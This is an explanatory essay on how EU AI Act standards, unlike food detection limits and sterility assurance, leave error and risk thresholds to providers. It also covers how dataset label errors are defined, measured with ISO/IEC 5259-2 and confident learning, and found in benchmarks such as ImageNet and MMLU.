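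### What a minimum detector would change

A dataset standard could set a minimum recall for the method used to look for errors. For example, it could accept a claim of "no errors found" only if the method finds at least 90% of the errors in test cases that an independent body keeps secret. A company whose method finds only 30% could no longer make the claim, and reports from different providers would be easier to compare.

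Recall is a proportion, so a minimum recall would still not limit the number of errors left. A detector with 90% recall leaves 200 errors in a dataset that started with 2,000, but 2,000 in one that started with 20,000. The FDA's rule for animal drugs, by contrast, sets a detection limit as a concentration, which caps the amount that can go unnoticed. To limit the remaining errors, the standard would also need a check on the corrected data. If senior doctors reviewed 1,000 random records from each company, they would expect to find about two wrong labels in one dataset and 14 in the other, whichever detectors the companies had used.

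The drafters could start from the harm, as the FDA does. For example, if they decided that no more than 15 of the 300 dangerous labels in the triage data should remain, the detector would need 95% recall on dangerous errors. A detector could reach 90% recall across all errors and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Its clean result would then be as uninformative as a low QCA reading in pork liver.

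Standards writers would also have to decide what happens when detectors improve. If the standard required the best available detector, a dataset that complied in 2028 could fail in 2030 even if no record had changed. A fixed detector would give providers more certainty but would become outdated, and providers might learn to remove only the errors it can find. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the minimum detector requirement fixed for a set period and raise it sooner if new detectors reveal errors that could hurt people.

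The rule on animal drugs also shows why a standard should not penalise providers for using a better detector than the minimum. If every extra error they found counted against them, they would have a reason to stop looking. A standard could instead judge all providers with the same minimum detector and require them to correct any other errors they find, without treating the discovery itself as a breach.

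## Assurance from the process instead of the product

"Sterile" is as absolute as "free of errors", because a syringe with a single living bacterium is not sterile. European law lets manufacturers label a package sterile without opening it to check, because they can show how they sterilised the contents. The standards for the AI Act also deal mostly with how a provider works, but it is much less clear how good working methods lead to a safe AI system.

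### What "sterile" means on a label

CEN's *EN 556-1:2024* covers devices that manufacturers sterilise in their final packaging, such as syringes. BSI's *New standard published on Sterility* calls it the harmonised standard on the subject and says that countries outside Europe, including Australia and China, have adopted it. The standard keeps the absolute definition of sterile, "free from viable micro-organisms", but lets a manufacturer label a device sterile if the probability of a living microorganism on or in it is at most one in a million. This limit is an assurance level, a stated maximum probability that a product fails the requirement.

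An inspector can count the insect fragments in a jar of peanut butter, but can't tell by looking at a syringe whether its probability of contamination is one in a million. A manufacturer that sells 100 million syringes at that limit should expect about 100 of them to be contaminated, and can't know which ones.

Testing finished syringes does not solve this. In a sterility test, a laboratory puts the item in a nutrient broth and waits to see whether anything grows, which makes the item unusable. Suppose that 1% of a batch is contaminated, 10,000 times the permitted rate. The chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one contaminated syringe is

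1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The laboratory would therefore pass this very bad batch 82% of the time. By the 3/n formula, a manufacturer would need three million clean syringes to show, with 95% confidence, that the contamination rate is below one in a million. Laboratory mistakes also matter, because if technicians accidentally contaminated one sample in 10,000, false alarms would outnumber real findings by 100 to one in a batch that just met the limit.

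So CEN instead requires manufacturers to keep records showing that the devices went through a validated sterilisation process, meaning one that the manufacturer has shown to achieve the one-in-a-million level. This is a process requirement, since it governs how people do and record their work, but it is tied to a stated result.

### How a validated process reaches one in a million

Steam, radiation and sterilising gases kill microorganisms at a roughly constant rate, so each extra minute kills about the same proportion of those still alive. Suppose that steam kills 90% of the microorganisms on a syringe every 1.5 minutes. Microbiologists call each tenfold fall a log reduction. If a syringe starts with N₀ microorganisms, the average number left after t minutes is

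N = N₀ × 10^(−t/1.5)

If a syringe starts with 100 microorganisms, ten are left after 1.5 minutes and one after three minutes. After six minutes the average is 0.01 per syringe, so about one syringe in 100 still has a survivor. After 12 minutes, or eight log reductions, the average is 0.000001, and the syringes meet the standard.

To validate the process, the manufacturer has to measure the starting load of 100 microorganisms and the 1.5 minutes per log reduction. It also has to show that the steam reaches every part of the batch. To measure the starting load, a laboratory takes syringes from normal production before sterilisation, washes off the microorganisms, grows them and counts the colonies. ISO (2026), the international standards body, warns in a draft on this method that nobody can count the microorganisms precisely and that the result depends on the technique. For example, if washing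 removes only half of them, the laboratory has to double its count.

Engineers measure the kill rate by exposing a known number of resistant spores for different lengths of time and counting the survivors. This works only while some spores survive, so the one-in-a-million figure is an extrapolation. Von Woedtke and Kramer explain in *The limits of sterility assurance* that manufacturers verify it by starting from extreme artificial contamination and showing a theoretical reduction of at least 12 logs. At 1.5 minutes per log, a 12-log reduction takes 18 minutes and would bring a million spores down to an average of 0.000001. If the 100 microorganisms on a real syringe die at least as fast as the spores, the chance that any survive is about one in ten billion.

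The large margin is useful because small changes have large effects. If a dirty component raised the starting load from 100 to 10,000, the 12-minute cycle would leave one contaminated syringe in 10,000, or 100 times too many. The same would happen if a log reduction took two minutes instead of 1.5. A test of 20 finished syringes would catch either problem only about once in 500 batches. Manufacturers therefore monitor every part of the process, including raw materials, storage and the packing room.

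Some products cannot survive such harsh treatment. Their manufacturers cannot relax the assurance level on their own, but they may ask the regulator to accept a higher probability. Accepting one requires considering the individual case and the manufacturer's risk management.

### EN 18286: limits chosen by the provider

The European Commission described the AI standards it wanted as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but the first to take effect, EN 18286, is mainly about how providers organise their work. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and, unlike ordinary quality standards, leaves out customers' expectations. Smith notes that this surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems.

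Clause 8.3 of the draft tells providers to translate the law into requirements for each AI system. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate. Before selling the system, the provider must also review whether they "can be met". A provider therefore cannot copy "free of errors" into its specification. The company with the triage software would have to write something like "at most 0.5% of labels are wrong in the judgement of two senior doctors". The draft sets conditions for the form of these criteria but not for how demanding they are.

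Clause 8.4 divides testing into verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, for example that it recognises 95% of urgent patients. Validation checks whether that specification is good enough for an emergency department. The tests have to be reproducible, follow best practice and cover foreseeable misuse. For verification, the provider's test plans must also include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The wording for validation is almost the same but omits "and verifiable". One company could require its software to recognise 99% of urgent patients and another 90%, and both would have set a numerical limit.

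The clause on data, 8.5, requires procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data, as appropriate and proportionate to the system's risk. It gives no acceptable error rate and no method for measuring the error rate. For details it relies on other standards, including the unfinished one on dataset quality. The clause on suppliers is more useful for label errors, because it applies to companies that label data for the provider. The provider must decide what checks it needs to ensure that supplied data meet its requirements, and keep records of those checks. If a contractor secretly did careless work, an auditor could at least ask what the provider had done to detect it.

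The provider has to monitor a system after it goes on sale and define what counts as a breach of its own quality objectives. The definition can include "tolerances or threshold ranges within which exceeding a threshold is considered acceptable". The provider therefore chooses both the limit and how far a system may exceed it before anyone has to act.

The draft does contain some fixed numbers. Under deadlines taken from the Act, a provider has to report a serious incident within 10 days if someone has died, within 2 days if it involves critical infrastructure, and within 15 days otherwise. There is no similar limit on how often a system may fail.

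According to Smith, the standard was not allowed to let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing from a list of controls as ISO/IEC 42001 permits. The draft partly meets this condition, since a provider that does not use a harmonised standard must justify its own solution with objective evidence. But the draft does not specify when a limit is too lax. An auditor can easily object to a missing limit, but would find it harder to explain why a limit of 90% is too low.

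ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its enquiry vote, both by number of countries and by population, and received 1,288 comments. The committee revised the draft before publication, and the formal vote on the revised version closed in June 2026. In the catalogue entry for the final text, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the scope no longer includes the word "improvement" and now specifies that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. The full text is available only for purchase, and the free sample is still the October 2025 draft. Given the number of comments, the committee may also have changed the clauses on limits.

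Even a lax limit could have some legal value. The draft's Annex ZA links clause 8.4 to the parts of Article 17 that require a provider to have procedures for quality control and testing. A provider that follows the clause would be presumed to have such procedures, but its system would not be presumed accurate enough. The annex covers risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which a separate standard addresses.

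### prEN 18228: acceptable risk without a level

The May 2026 draft of that standard, prEN 18228, available as a preview from iTeh, defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm. It has the same basic structure as ISO 14971, the medical device standard. The provider evaluates the residual risk first for individual hazards and then for the whole system. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

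Suppose a hospital uses the triage software for 50,000 emergency patients a year, and the software wrongly marks 50 urgent patients as able to wait. The provider adds a safeguard that requires a nurse to confirm every low-urgency result. The nurses catch 40 of the 50 mistakes, and one of the other ten patients suffers serious harm. The residual risk is acceptable if the provider chose a criterion of at most one serious injury per 50,000 patients, but the same software and safeguard would fail if it chose one per 100,000.

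The provider must evaluate the overall risk separately because small risks add up. The software might also confuse two patients' records, stop working during a busy night, or make nurses less attentive. If five such hazards each cause one serious injury a year, each meets the criterion, but together they cause five. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the provider documents it and describes it in the instructions for use.

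The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and one of its annexes covers such evidence for risk criteria. Data can show that the software injures one patient in 50,000, but not whether that rate is acceptable. A criterion for acceptable risk can therefore probably be "objective" only in the sense that the provider has documented the facts behind it and worded it clearly enough for two assessors to reach the same answer.

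The draft's introduction also tells providers to take the "state of the art" into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. It defines this as the stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note adds that this means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats the phrase as one of the Act's normative yardsticks. The definition works fairly well for judging safeguards. If most makers of triage software have nurses confirm low-urgency results, a provider that omits this step will have trouble justifying the omission. But if every product on the market injures one patient in 50,000, the definition does not settle whether that is too many.

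Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) made a related criticism of the Commission's earlier proposal for the Act, which would have required providers to reduce residual risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. They argued that this criterion was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would produce neither a proportionate burden nor trustworthy systems. They preferred Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made the value judgements involved more explicit.

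The adopted Act requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes the judgement. Under prEN 18228, the provider makes it first, although an authority can disagree later. The patients who might suffer the injury need not have any influence. An annex to draft EN 18286 recommends but does not require that providers consult affected people about the criteria.

### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

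Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choices a provider has to make before it can claim to meet this requirement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data are suitable for measuring them and what threshold to set for acceptance. Its main example is software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

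One such app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. But melanoma is so rare that a program could get a similar score in the general population by never reporting it. The table assumes that 200 out of 100,000 people have melanoma, and compares a program that never reports melanoma with two invented ones that do look for it. Recall is the share of melanomas that a program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

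| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no melanoma" | 0 of 200 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none (no alarms) |
| A | 190 of 200 | 5,000 | 95.0% | 95% | 3.7% |
| B | 120 of 200 | 300 | 99.6% | 60% | 29% |

If a provider requires 99% accuracy, program B and the useless program pass, but program A fails. If it requires 90% recall, only A passes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.07 for A and 0.39 for B, so a provider that relied on it would choose B, which misses 80 melanomas.

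A provider can instead decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. In this example, B is better if the number is below about 67, and A is better if it is higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even using such a factor is ethically controversial, because it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service.

The choice of test data can hide further problems. Program A misses ten of 200 melanomas. If all ten patients belong to a group with darker skin that accounts for only 20 of the melanomas, recall is 50% for that group and 100% for everyone else. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend to use a system, which would reveal the difference. But with only 20 cases, the true recall for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Estimates are even less certain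 for combinations, such as older women with darker skin, because each combination contains fewer patients.

The right threshold also depends on what the software replaces. If a hospital uses it instead of yearly examinations by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. Comparing software with people also requires deciding whether the standard is an average doctor or the best one, and whether the software has to do better on every metric. Where the software does something entirely new, there is no existing practice to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

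Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not expect the harmonised standards to make these choices. European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgements, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates for most uses. The standards will therefore probably describe how to select, measure and document metrics, and leave the decisions to providers and, ultimately, the authorities that enforce the Act. Accuracy now has its own draft, listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* as part 4 of prEN 18229. The draft covers AI systems in every sector, so it is unlikely to set a minimum recall for melanoma software. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but it is unclear whether anyone is developing them.

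### Does machine learning have anything like a kill rate?

The rules for sterile devices and for AI systems both rely on documented procedures, but only sterilisation has a validated model linking the procedure to the result. Manufacturers can use the starting load, the kill rate and the time in the steriliser to calculate the chance that a microbe survives. Knowing how many people labelled the data, how long they trained and how often a supervisor checked them doesn't let an AI provider calculate the error rate, let alone how many patients the system will harm.

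Each review of a dataset's labels removes a share of the remaining errors, somewhat as sterilisation kills a share of the surviving microbes. The share of errors removed shrinks with each review because reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult ones. Microbiologists handle the same problem by testing their sterilisation process on unusually resistant spores. A provider could likewise test its reviews by planting unusually difficult errors, but nobody has shown which planted errors are at least as hard to find as the worst real ones.

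A few machine learning methods do guarantee a result through the process. In differentially private training, a developer adds random noise while the model learns, which provably limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. An auditor can therefore check the procedure and the amount of noise instead of trying to extract private data from the model. This is quite close to how EN 556-1 works, but the guarantee covers only privacy, so a model that meets it can still wrongly classify urgent patients as able to wait.

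Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention another method, conformal prediction, as a way to measure uncertainty. It deals with wrong answers directly. The triage company would set aside some labelled patients and use them to calibrate the software. For each new patient, the software would output "urgent", "can wait" or both, and a nurse would decide whenever it gave both. The company can choose the settings so that the output includes the right answer at least 95% of the time, whatever model the software uses.

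The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those the company set aside, so it could fail during an epidemic. It is also an average over all patients. The software could be wrong for 23% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and for 3% of everyone else, and still be right 95% of the time overall. If the labels of the patients set aside are wrong, the software will learn to match the wrong answers.

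The most important difference from sterilisation is that conformal prediction does not extrapolate. Engineers can measure a steriliser's kill rate while there are still enough microbes to count, then use it to calculate survival at levels too low to count. To guarantee a one-in-a-million error rate with conformal prediction, the company would have to set aside about a million correctly labelled patients, so it would again be testing an enormous sample. Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average performance will improve with more data and computing power, but they cannot work out from this how often the model will make a particular dangerous mistake.

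People also try to get around AI safeguards, whereas microorganisms don't look for weaknesses in the steriliser. A filter that stopped every harmful request in last year's tests may fail once somebody finds a new way to phrase one. Even an accurate model of past failures could stop working when users change their behaviour.

### When nobody can calculate the risk

A defender of the AI standards could reply that this comparison is unfair. Microbiologists have studied a single, well-defined hazard for decades, while nobody can yet calculate how likely a new AI system is to fail in ways its developers did not anticipate. If a standard demanded a one-in-a-million failure rate now, providers could claim to meet it only by choosing convenient assumptions. But they can look for hazards, set limits, monitor their systems and correct mistakes without knowing the exact probability of harm. These duties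 also produce information that regulators could use later. If all providers of triage software recorded missed urgent cases in the same way, regulators could eventually learn which procedures lead to fewer of them.

Process requirements make sense for hazards that are hard to quantify, since the alternatives today are an arbitrary number, a ban or no rule at all. There is less reason to let every provider choose its own limits, because some hazards are easier to quantify. A hospital can count how many urgent patients its triage software assigned to wait. For a common and well-defined task like triage, a standard could set a default limit and let a provider exceed it only with permission from an outside body, as makers of delicate medical devices have to do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses, but a default for emergency triage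 would not have to suit hiring or credit scoring. They also doubt that even standards for particular tasks will give explicit guidance on value judgements.

Where a default is not possible, a standard can at least make the provider's choice of limit easier to challenge by requiring the provider to set it before testing and explain any later change. The draft of EN 18286 already requires version control for documents, which would help an inspector notice that a company had lowered its limit from 95% to 90% after a failed test. But a company can keep perfect records of a limit that was too low from the start, so outsiders need to see the limit as well as the procedure.

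Under Article 15, providers have to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If a hospital compares a triage product that recognises 95% of urgent patients with one that recognises 90%, the second may still be better if its provider tested it on more difficult cases. To make the figures comparable, a standard for triage software would have to specify both the metric and the test data, which it could do without deciding how many missed patients are acceptable.

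## What counts as an error in a dataset

Tolerances, detectors and test plans all depend on counting errors, so they need a definition of an error. The errors counted are usually in reference labels, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. A label error is a reference label that is wrong under a stated rule for judging labels. Changing the rule can double or halve the number of errors in the same data. Datasets can also have faults that don't involve labels.

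### Five faults in one set of X-rays

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays for software that detects pneumonia. Each has a label from the hospital's records, either "pneumonia" or "clear". The developer has three doctors read every image independently, without seeing its label, and all three agree with the label on 880 images.

All three doctors contradict the label on 20 images. Most of these labels are plain mistakes. A clerk may have clicked the wrong menu entry, or a program that extracts labels from written reports may have missed the "no" in "no sign of pneumonia". Correcting such a label takes almost no effort once someone has found it.

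Ten images are ambiguous because the patients moved, and all three doctors say they cannot tell. More readings will not help. The developer can drop the images, mark them as unreadable or look for the answer in the patients' files. Unclear instructions can also make an item ambiguous. If they do not specify whether a scar from last year's pneumonia counts, careful doctors will give different answers until somebody rewrites the instructions.

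The doctors split two to one on the other 90 images. The majority rejects the label on 30 of them and accepts it on 60. Some of these splits come from carelessness, but others are defensible disagreements. For example, an image may be sharp and the instructions clear, but one experienced doctor reads a faint shadow as early pneumonia and another as a normal blood vessel. If the developer stores only the majority's answer, later users cannot tell that the case was difficult.

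The hospital took 1,040 X-rays in the period, but 40 never reached the developer because a file transfer failed. These missing records don't make any of the 1,000 labels wrong, but if the transfer failed during a flu outbreak, the dataset may lack the cases that matter most for the software.

All the X-rays also came from the adult emergency department, but the hospital wants to use the software on children too, so the sample is unrepresentative. To find this fault, someone has to compare the set with the patients it is supposed to represent, because checking the images again would not reveal it.

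Even if the developer counts only labels, the error rate depends on how many doctors have to object.

| Rule for counting a label as wrong | Labels counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three doctors reject it | 20 | 2% |
| At least two reject it | 50 | 5% |
| At least one rejects it | 110 | 11% |
| Not all three confirm it | 120 | 12% |

With a tolerance of 3%, the set passes under the first rule and fails under the others. The first rule is useful for finding labels that certainly need changing. The last rule is better for choosing images clear enough to test software on, since it also excludes blurred ones.

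All four rules rely on what doctors can see in the image. In the first hours of pneumonia, an X-ray may look normal while a more sensitive CT scan already shows the infection. The label "clear" then fits the X-ray even though the patient has pneumonia. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review of medical data quality, defines accuracy as agreement with "the true clinical state". By that definition the label is an error, although all three doctors would confirm it.

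### The measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2

ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in November 2024, is the international standard on measuring the quality of data for machine learning. CEN adopted it unchanged as a European standard in May 2025, though adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, classified its measures together with those of an older standard that it builds on, ISO/IEC 25024. Most of them are simple ratios:

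X = A / B

B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and A is the number that meet it. For syntactic accuracy, the elements are data items, and A is the number with "syntactically accurate values", meaning values that have the right form or come from the right list. In the X-ray set, the misspelling "pnuemonia" fails, but the label "clear" on an obvious case of pneumonia passes.

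Semantic accuracy is closer to what most people mean by an error, because it is measured by counting the values that match the truth. However, the resulting ratio does not help anyone decide whether a particular value is true. Jung and colleagues make the same criticism of the measure for syntactic accuracy, writing that it "simply moves the problem to another level without solving it".

They also tested the measures by adding errors to a table of 1,000 records that researchers often use as a benchmark for data cleaning. When they put typing errors into half the values of the affected columns, the score for syntactic accuracy fell by 0.488 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead replaced half the values with others from the same column, it fell by only 0.004, because nearly every wrong value was still a valid one. A mislabelled X-ray is the same kind of error, since its label is valid but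 wrong. A range check missed numbers that were 100 times too small because they were still within the permitted interval. The score on another measure improved by 0.376 when they added typing errors, because it increases with the number of unique values and each typing error tended to create one.

To measure semantic accuracy, Jung and colleagues used a large language model to assess each value in the context of its record. The score fell by 0.567 when they swapped values. But the method needs about 33 million requests for one pass over a table of 745,380 patients. It also defines an error as whatever the model labels as wrong.

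The standard has several measures of completeness, which can give very different results for the same data. Value completeness is the share of cells that are not empty, record completeness is the share of rows with no empty cell, and label completeness covers missing labels. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, gives an example of five pump records with five fields each. Three readings are missing, so 22 of the 25 values are present and value completeness is 88%. The missing readings are in three different records, so record completeness is only 40%.

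None of these ratios would reveal the 40 lost X-rays if B counted only the records that arrived. The developer would need the hospital's own list of 1,040 to notice that any were missing. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which engineers often measure completeness record by record while the AI Act also covers whether the data include the relevant populations.

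### Why representativeness is harder to measure

ISO/IEC 5259-2 also has a "representativeness ratio", but Jung and colleagues class it among the measures that can't be automated because they need expert judgement. Someone has to choose the target population. The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines this as the population "to which inferences are to be made". Someone also has to decide which differences between people matter. For pneumonia software, age probably matters more than eye colour.

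ETSI gives a formula for a related quality, coverage:

coverage = categories present in the data / categories required × 100%

A sales dataset with records from eight of a country's ten regions has 80% coverage. The coverage formula counts a category as present even if it has only one record, so a single X-ray of a child would be enough to cover children. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, divides representativeness into variety, dataset size, level of detail and the balance between target classes. These are easier to calculate than representativeness as a whole, but a large, detailed and balanced dataset can still leave out the patients who matter most.

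A practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) described how a team may study 10,000 vehicle crashes and believe it understands them, but lack the 10% of crashes that account for 95% of fatal accidents. A sample that matched the general pattern of crashes could still contain too few fatal ones to test a safety system.

Radiology has no settled method either. *Navigating uncharted waters*, which covers radiology and the AI Act, found that most papers on AI systems in radiology did not explain how to quantify whether their data were representative and complete.

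### What the draft dataset standard covers

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft standard prEN 18284 will contain requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets. It will define "metrics and methodology" for assessing characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology. DIN lists September 2024 as the project's start date.

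Davenport, who convenes the working group, outlined the draft as it stood in June 2025. It began with planning and governing a dataset, then had separate clauses on raw data and on annotations, which include labels. Later clauses covered releasing a dataset, maintaining it until it is retired, and using it in AI.

Separating raw data from annotations fits the X-ray example well. The developer has to fix a blurred image by taking or finding a better one, and a wrong label by asking the doctors again. Both clauses also covered poisoning (deliberate tampering) and referred to the cybersecurity standard for it. For bias, they referred to a separate draft, where Davenport's group still wanted help with how to measure it.

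The clause on using datasets emphasised the "semantic independence of testing data". This presumably means that test items should not repeat the content of training items in another form. Two X-rays of the same patient taken an hour apart, one in each set, would probably break this rule even though they are different files.

The stated scope includes ways to measure correctness, but neither it nor Davenport's outline mentions an acceptable error rate or who should judge whether a label is correct. Without a rule on who judges, two providers could apply the same formula to the same X-rays and report error rates of 2% and 11%.

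### How experts set reference labels for medical AI

The FDA has long faced the question of who should judge whether diagnostic software is right. A company that wants to sell such software has to show how often its results are correct, so it needs something to compare them with, which the FDA calls the reference standard. The FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images accepts evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy or a later examination, as well as the judgement of doctors who review the images.

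A company that relies on doctors should tell the FDA how many it used, how experienced they were, what instructions they had and how it combined their answers. Two radiologists often read each image independently and a third decides when they disagree, a form of adjudication. Other companies take a majority vote or have the doctors discuss an image until they agree. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the rules for medical AI, also recommends using several expert raters where possible and an agreed method for reaching consensus.

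Even a good panel makes mistakes. If each of three doctors is right about 90% of images and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The panel would therefore be wrong about 28 of 1,000 images, so it could not show that a dataset meets a 1% tolerance. A panel of five such doctors would be wrong about nine. Real doctors tend to miss the same faint signs, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation suggests.

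Adjudication can correct some mistakes that a majority vote leaves in place. Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, compared majority votes with adjudicated grades for retinal photographs used to check for damage from diabetes. The most common reason for a difference, at 36%, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A doctor who is alone in noticing a bulge will be outvoted, but can point it out in a discussion. However, junior doctors may defer to a confident senior colleague during the discussion.

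Suppose the three doctors in the X-ray example discuss the 90 images on which they had split. They restore 12 of the 30 labels that the majority had rejected, and reject nine of the 60 that it had accepted. The number of errors falls only from 50 to 47, and the error rate from 5% to 4.7%. Yet majority vote and discussion give different results for 21 images, which matters to a developer who wants to correct the labels.

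Some labels can also be partly right. In another of ETSI's examples, an auditor checks ten labels on street images for self-driving cars. Each label consists of an object's name and a box around it. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match an expert-validated "gold standard", and a box matches only if its overlap score with the expert's box is at least 0.9. Seven labels are correct by that rule. Eight would be correct if the minimum overlap were 0.85, and only three if it were 0.95.

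### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Having three doctors read every image is too expensive for a dataset of millions. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a cheaper method, in which a model trained on the data picks out the labels most likely to be wrong and people review only those.

The table shows ten X-rays, five with each stored label. For each image, a model has estimated the probability of pneumonia and the probability that the lungs are clear.

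| Image | Stored label | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of clear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.15 | label supported |
| 2 | pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.25 | label supported |
| 3 | pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.35 | label supported |
| 4 | pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.60 | not counted |
| 5 | pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | probably mislabelled |
| 6 | clear | 0.04 | 0.96 | label supported |
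| 7 | clear | 0.05 | 0.95 | label supported |
| 8 | clear | 0.06 | 0.94 | label supported |
| 9 | clear | 0.25 | 0.75 | not counted |
| 10 | clear | 0.60 | 0.40 | probably mislabelled |

The model must not have trained on the image whose label it is checking, because it could have memorised a wrong label and would then confirm it. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) explains that the original method avoids this with four-fold cross-validation. The developer trains the model on three-quarters of the data, uses it to check the labels in the remaining quarter, and repeats this for each quarter.

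The next step is to calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the images labeled with it. For pneumonia this is the average of 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.55. For clear it is 0.80. The model is usually less confident about pneumonia, so an image can count as pneumonia at a lower probability.

The developer then counts each image under the class whose threshold it reaches. Image 5 is labeled "pneumonia", but its probability of being clear is 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80, so the method flags it. The method also flags image 10, whose probability of pneumonia, 0.60, reaches the threshold for that class. Image 4 has a 0.60 probability of being clear, which is below the threshold for clear images, so the method does not flag it. A simpler rule that flagged every image on which the model disagreed with the label would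 have flagged image 4 too. If an image reaches both thresholds, which can happen when they are low, the developer counts it under the more probable class.

The counts also give an estimate of the total number of errors. Among the five images labelled "pneumonia", the method counted three as pneumonia and one as clear, and left one out. Scaling these counts up to all five images gives an estimate of 1.25 errors. The estimate for the other class is the same, so the method estimates that 2.5 of the ten labels are wrong, although it flags only two.

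A flagged label is only a possible error. The model may have flagged image 10 because a pacemaker makes the image unusual, or it may have learned a mistake that runs through all the labels, such as one hospital's habit of recording every cough as pneumonia. In that case it would leave the wrong labels unflagged and might flag the right ones. The people who review the flagged images make the final decision, so their rule for what counts as an error still determines the error rate.

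### What auditors found in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used the method in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) to check ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They had online workers review flagged items and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items, so it excludes any errors the model missed.

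Five workers saw each item with its stored label and the label the model predicted. They could choose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the stored label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. The published counts for ImageNet also let readers apply other rules. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and the part the researchers checked contains 50,000 images.

| Rule for ImageNet | Images counted | Share of 50,000 |
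|---|---|---|
| The model flagged the label | 5,440 | 10.9% |
| Fewer than three workers chose the stored label | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| As above, and a majority agreed on another answer | 2,318 | 4.6% |
| A majority chose the model's label instead | 1,428 | 2.9% |

The second rule treats 597 images as errors because most workers saw both objects, for example a desk and the computer on it. The stored label described something in the photograph, but ImageNet allows only one label per image. On another 598 images, the workers reached no majority. Someone checking whether labels are false would probably not count either group as errors, but someone using the images as test questions with one right answer should count both.

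In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) judged a dataset the way one would judge an exam. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that developers have often used to compare language models. Experts rechecked 100 questions in each subject for a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. The researchers counted wrong answers in the key as errors, along with unclear questions and questions with several right answers or none. They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error. The rate varied widely between subjects, reaching 57% among the virology questions they analysed.

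Two more recent reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists, found different error rates. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two reviews did not cover exactly the same questions, and they also used different rules for what counts as an error. A specialist may accept an answer that some paper contradicts, or reject one that no paper addresses.

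ChestX-ray14 contains more than 100,000 chest X-rays, with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' written reports. The dataset's makers had checked the labels against reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked a sample against the images themselves in *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020). For most findings, the share of positive labels that were right was 10% to 30% lower than the makers had stated. A report doesn't fully describe an image, because the radiologist may know the patient's history and write mainly about what is new. A label can therefore match the report and still be wrong about the image.

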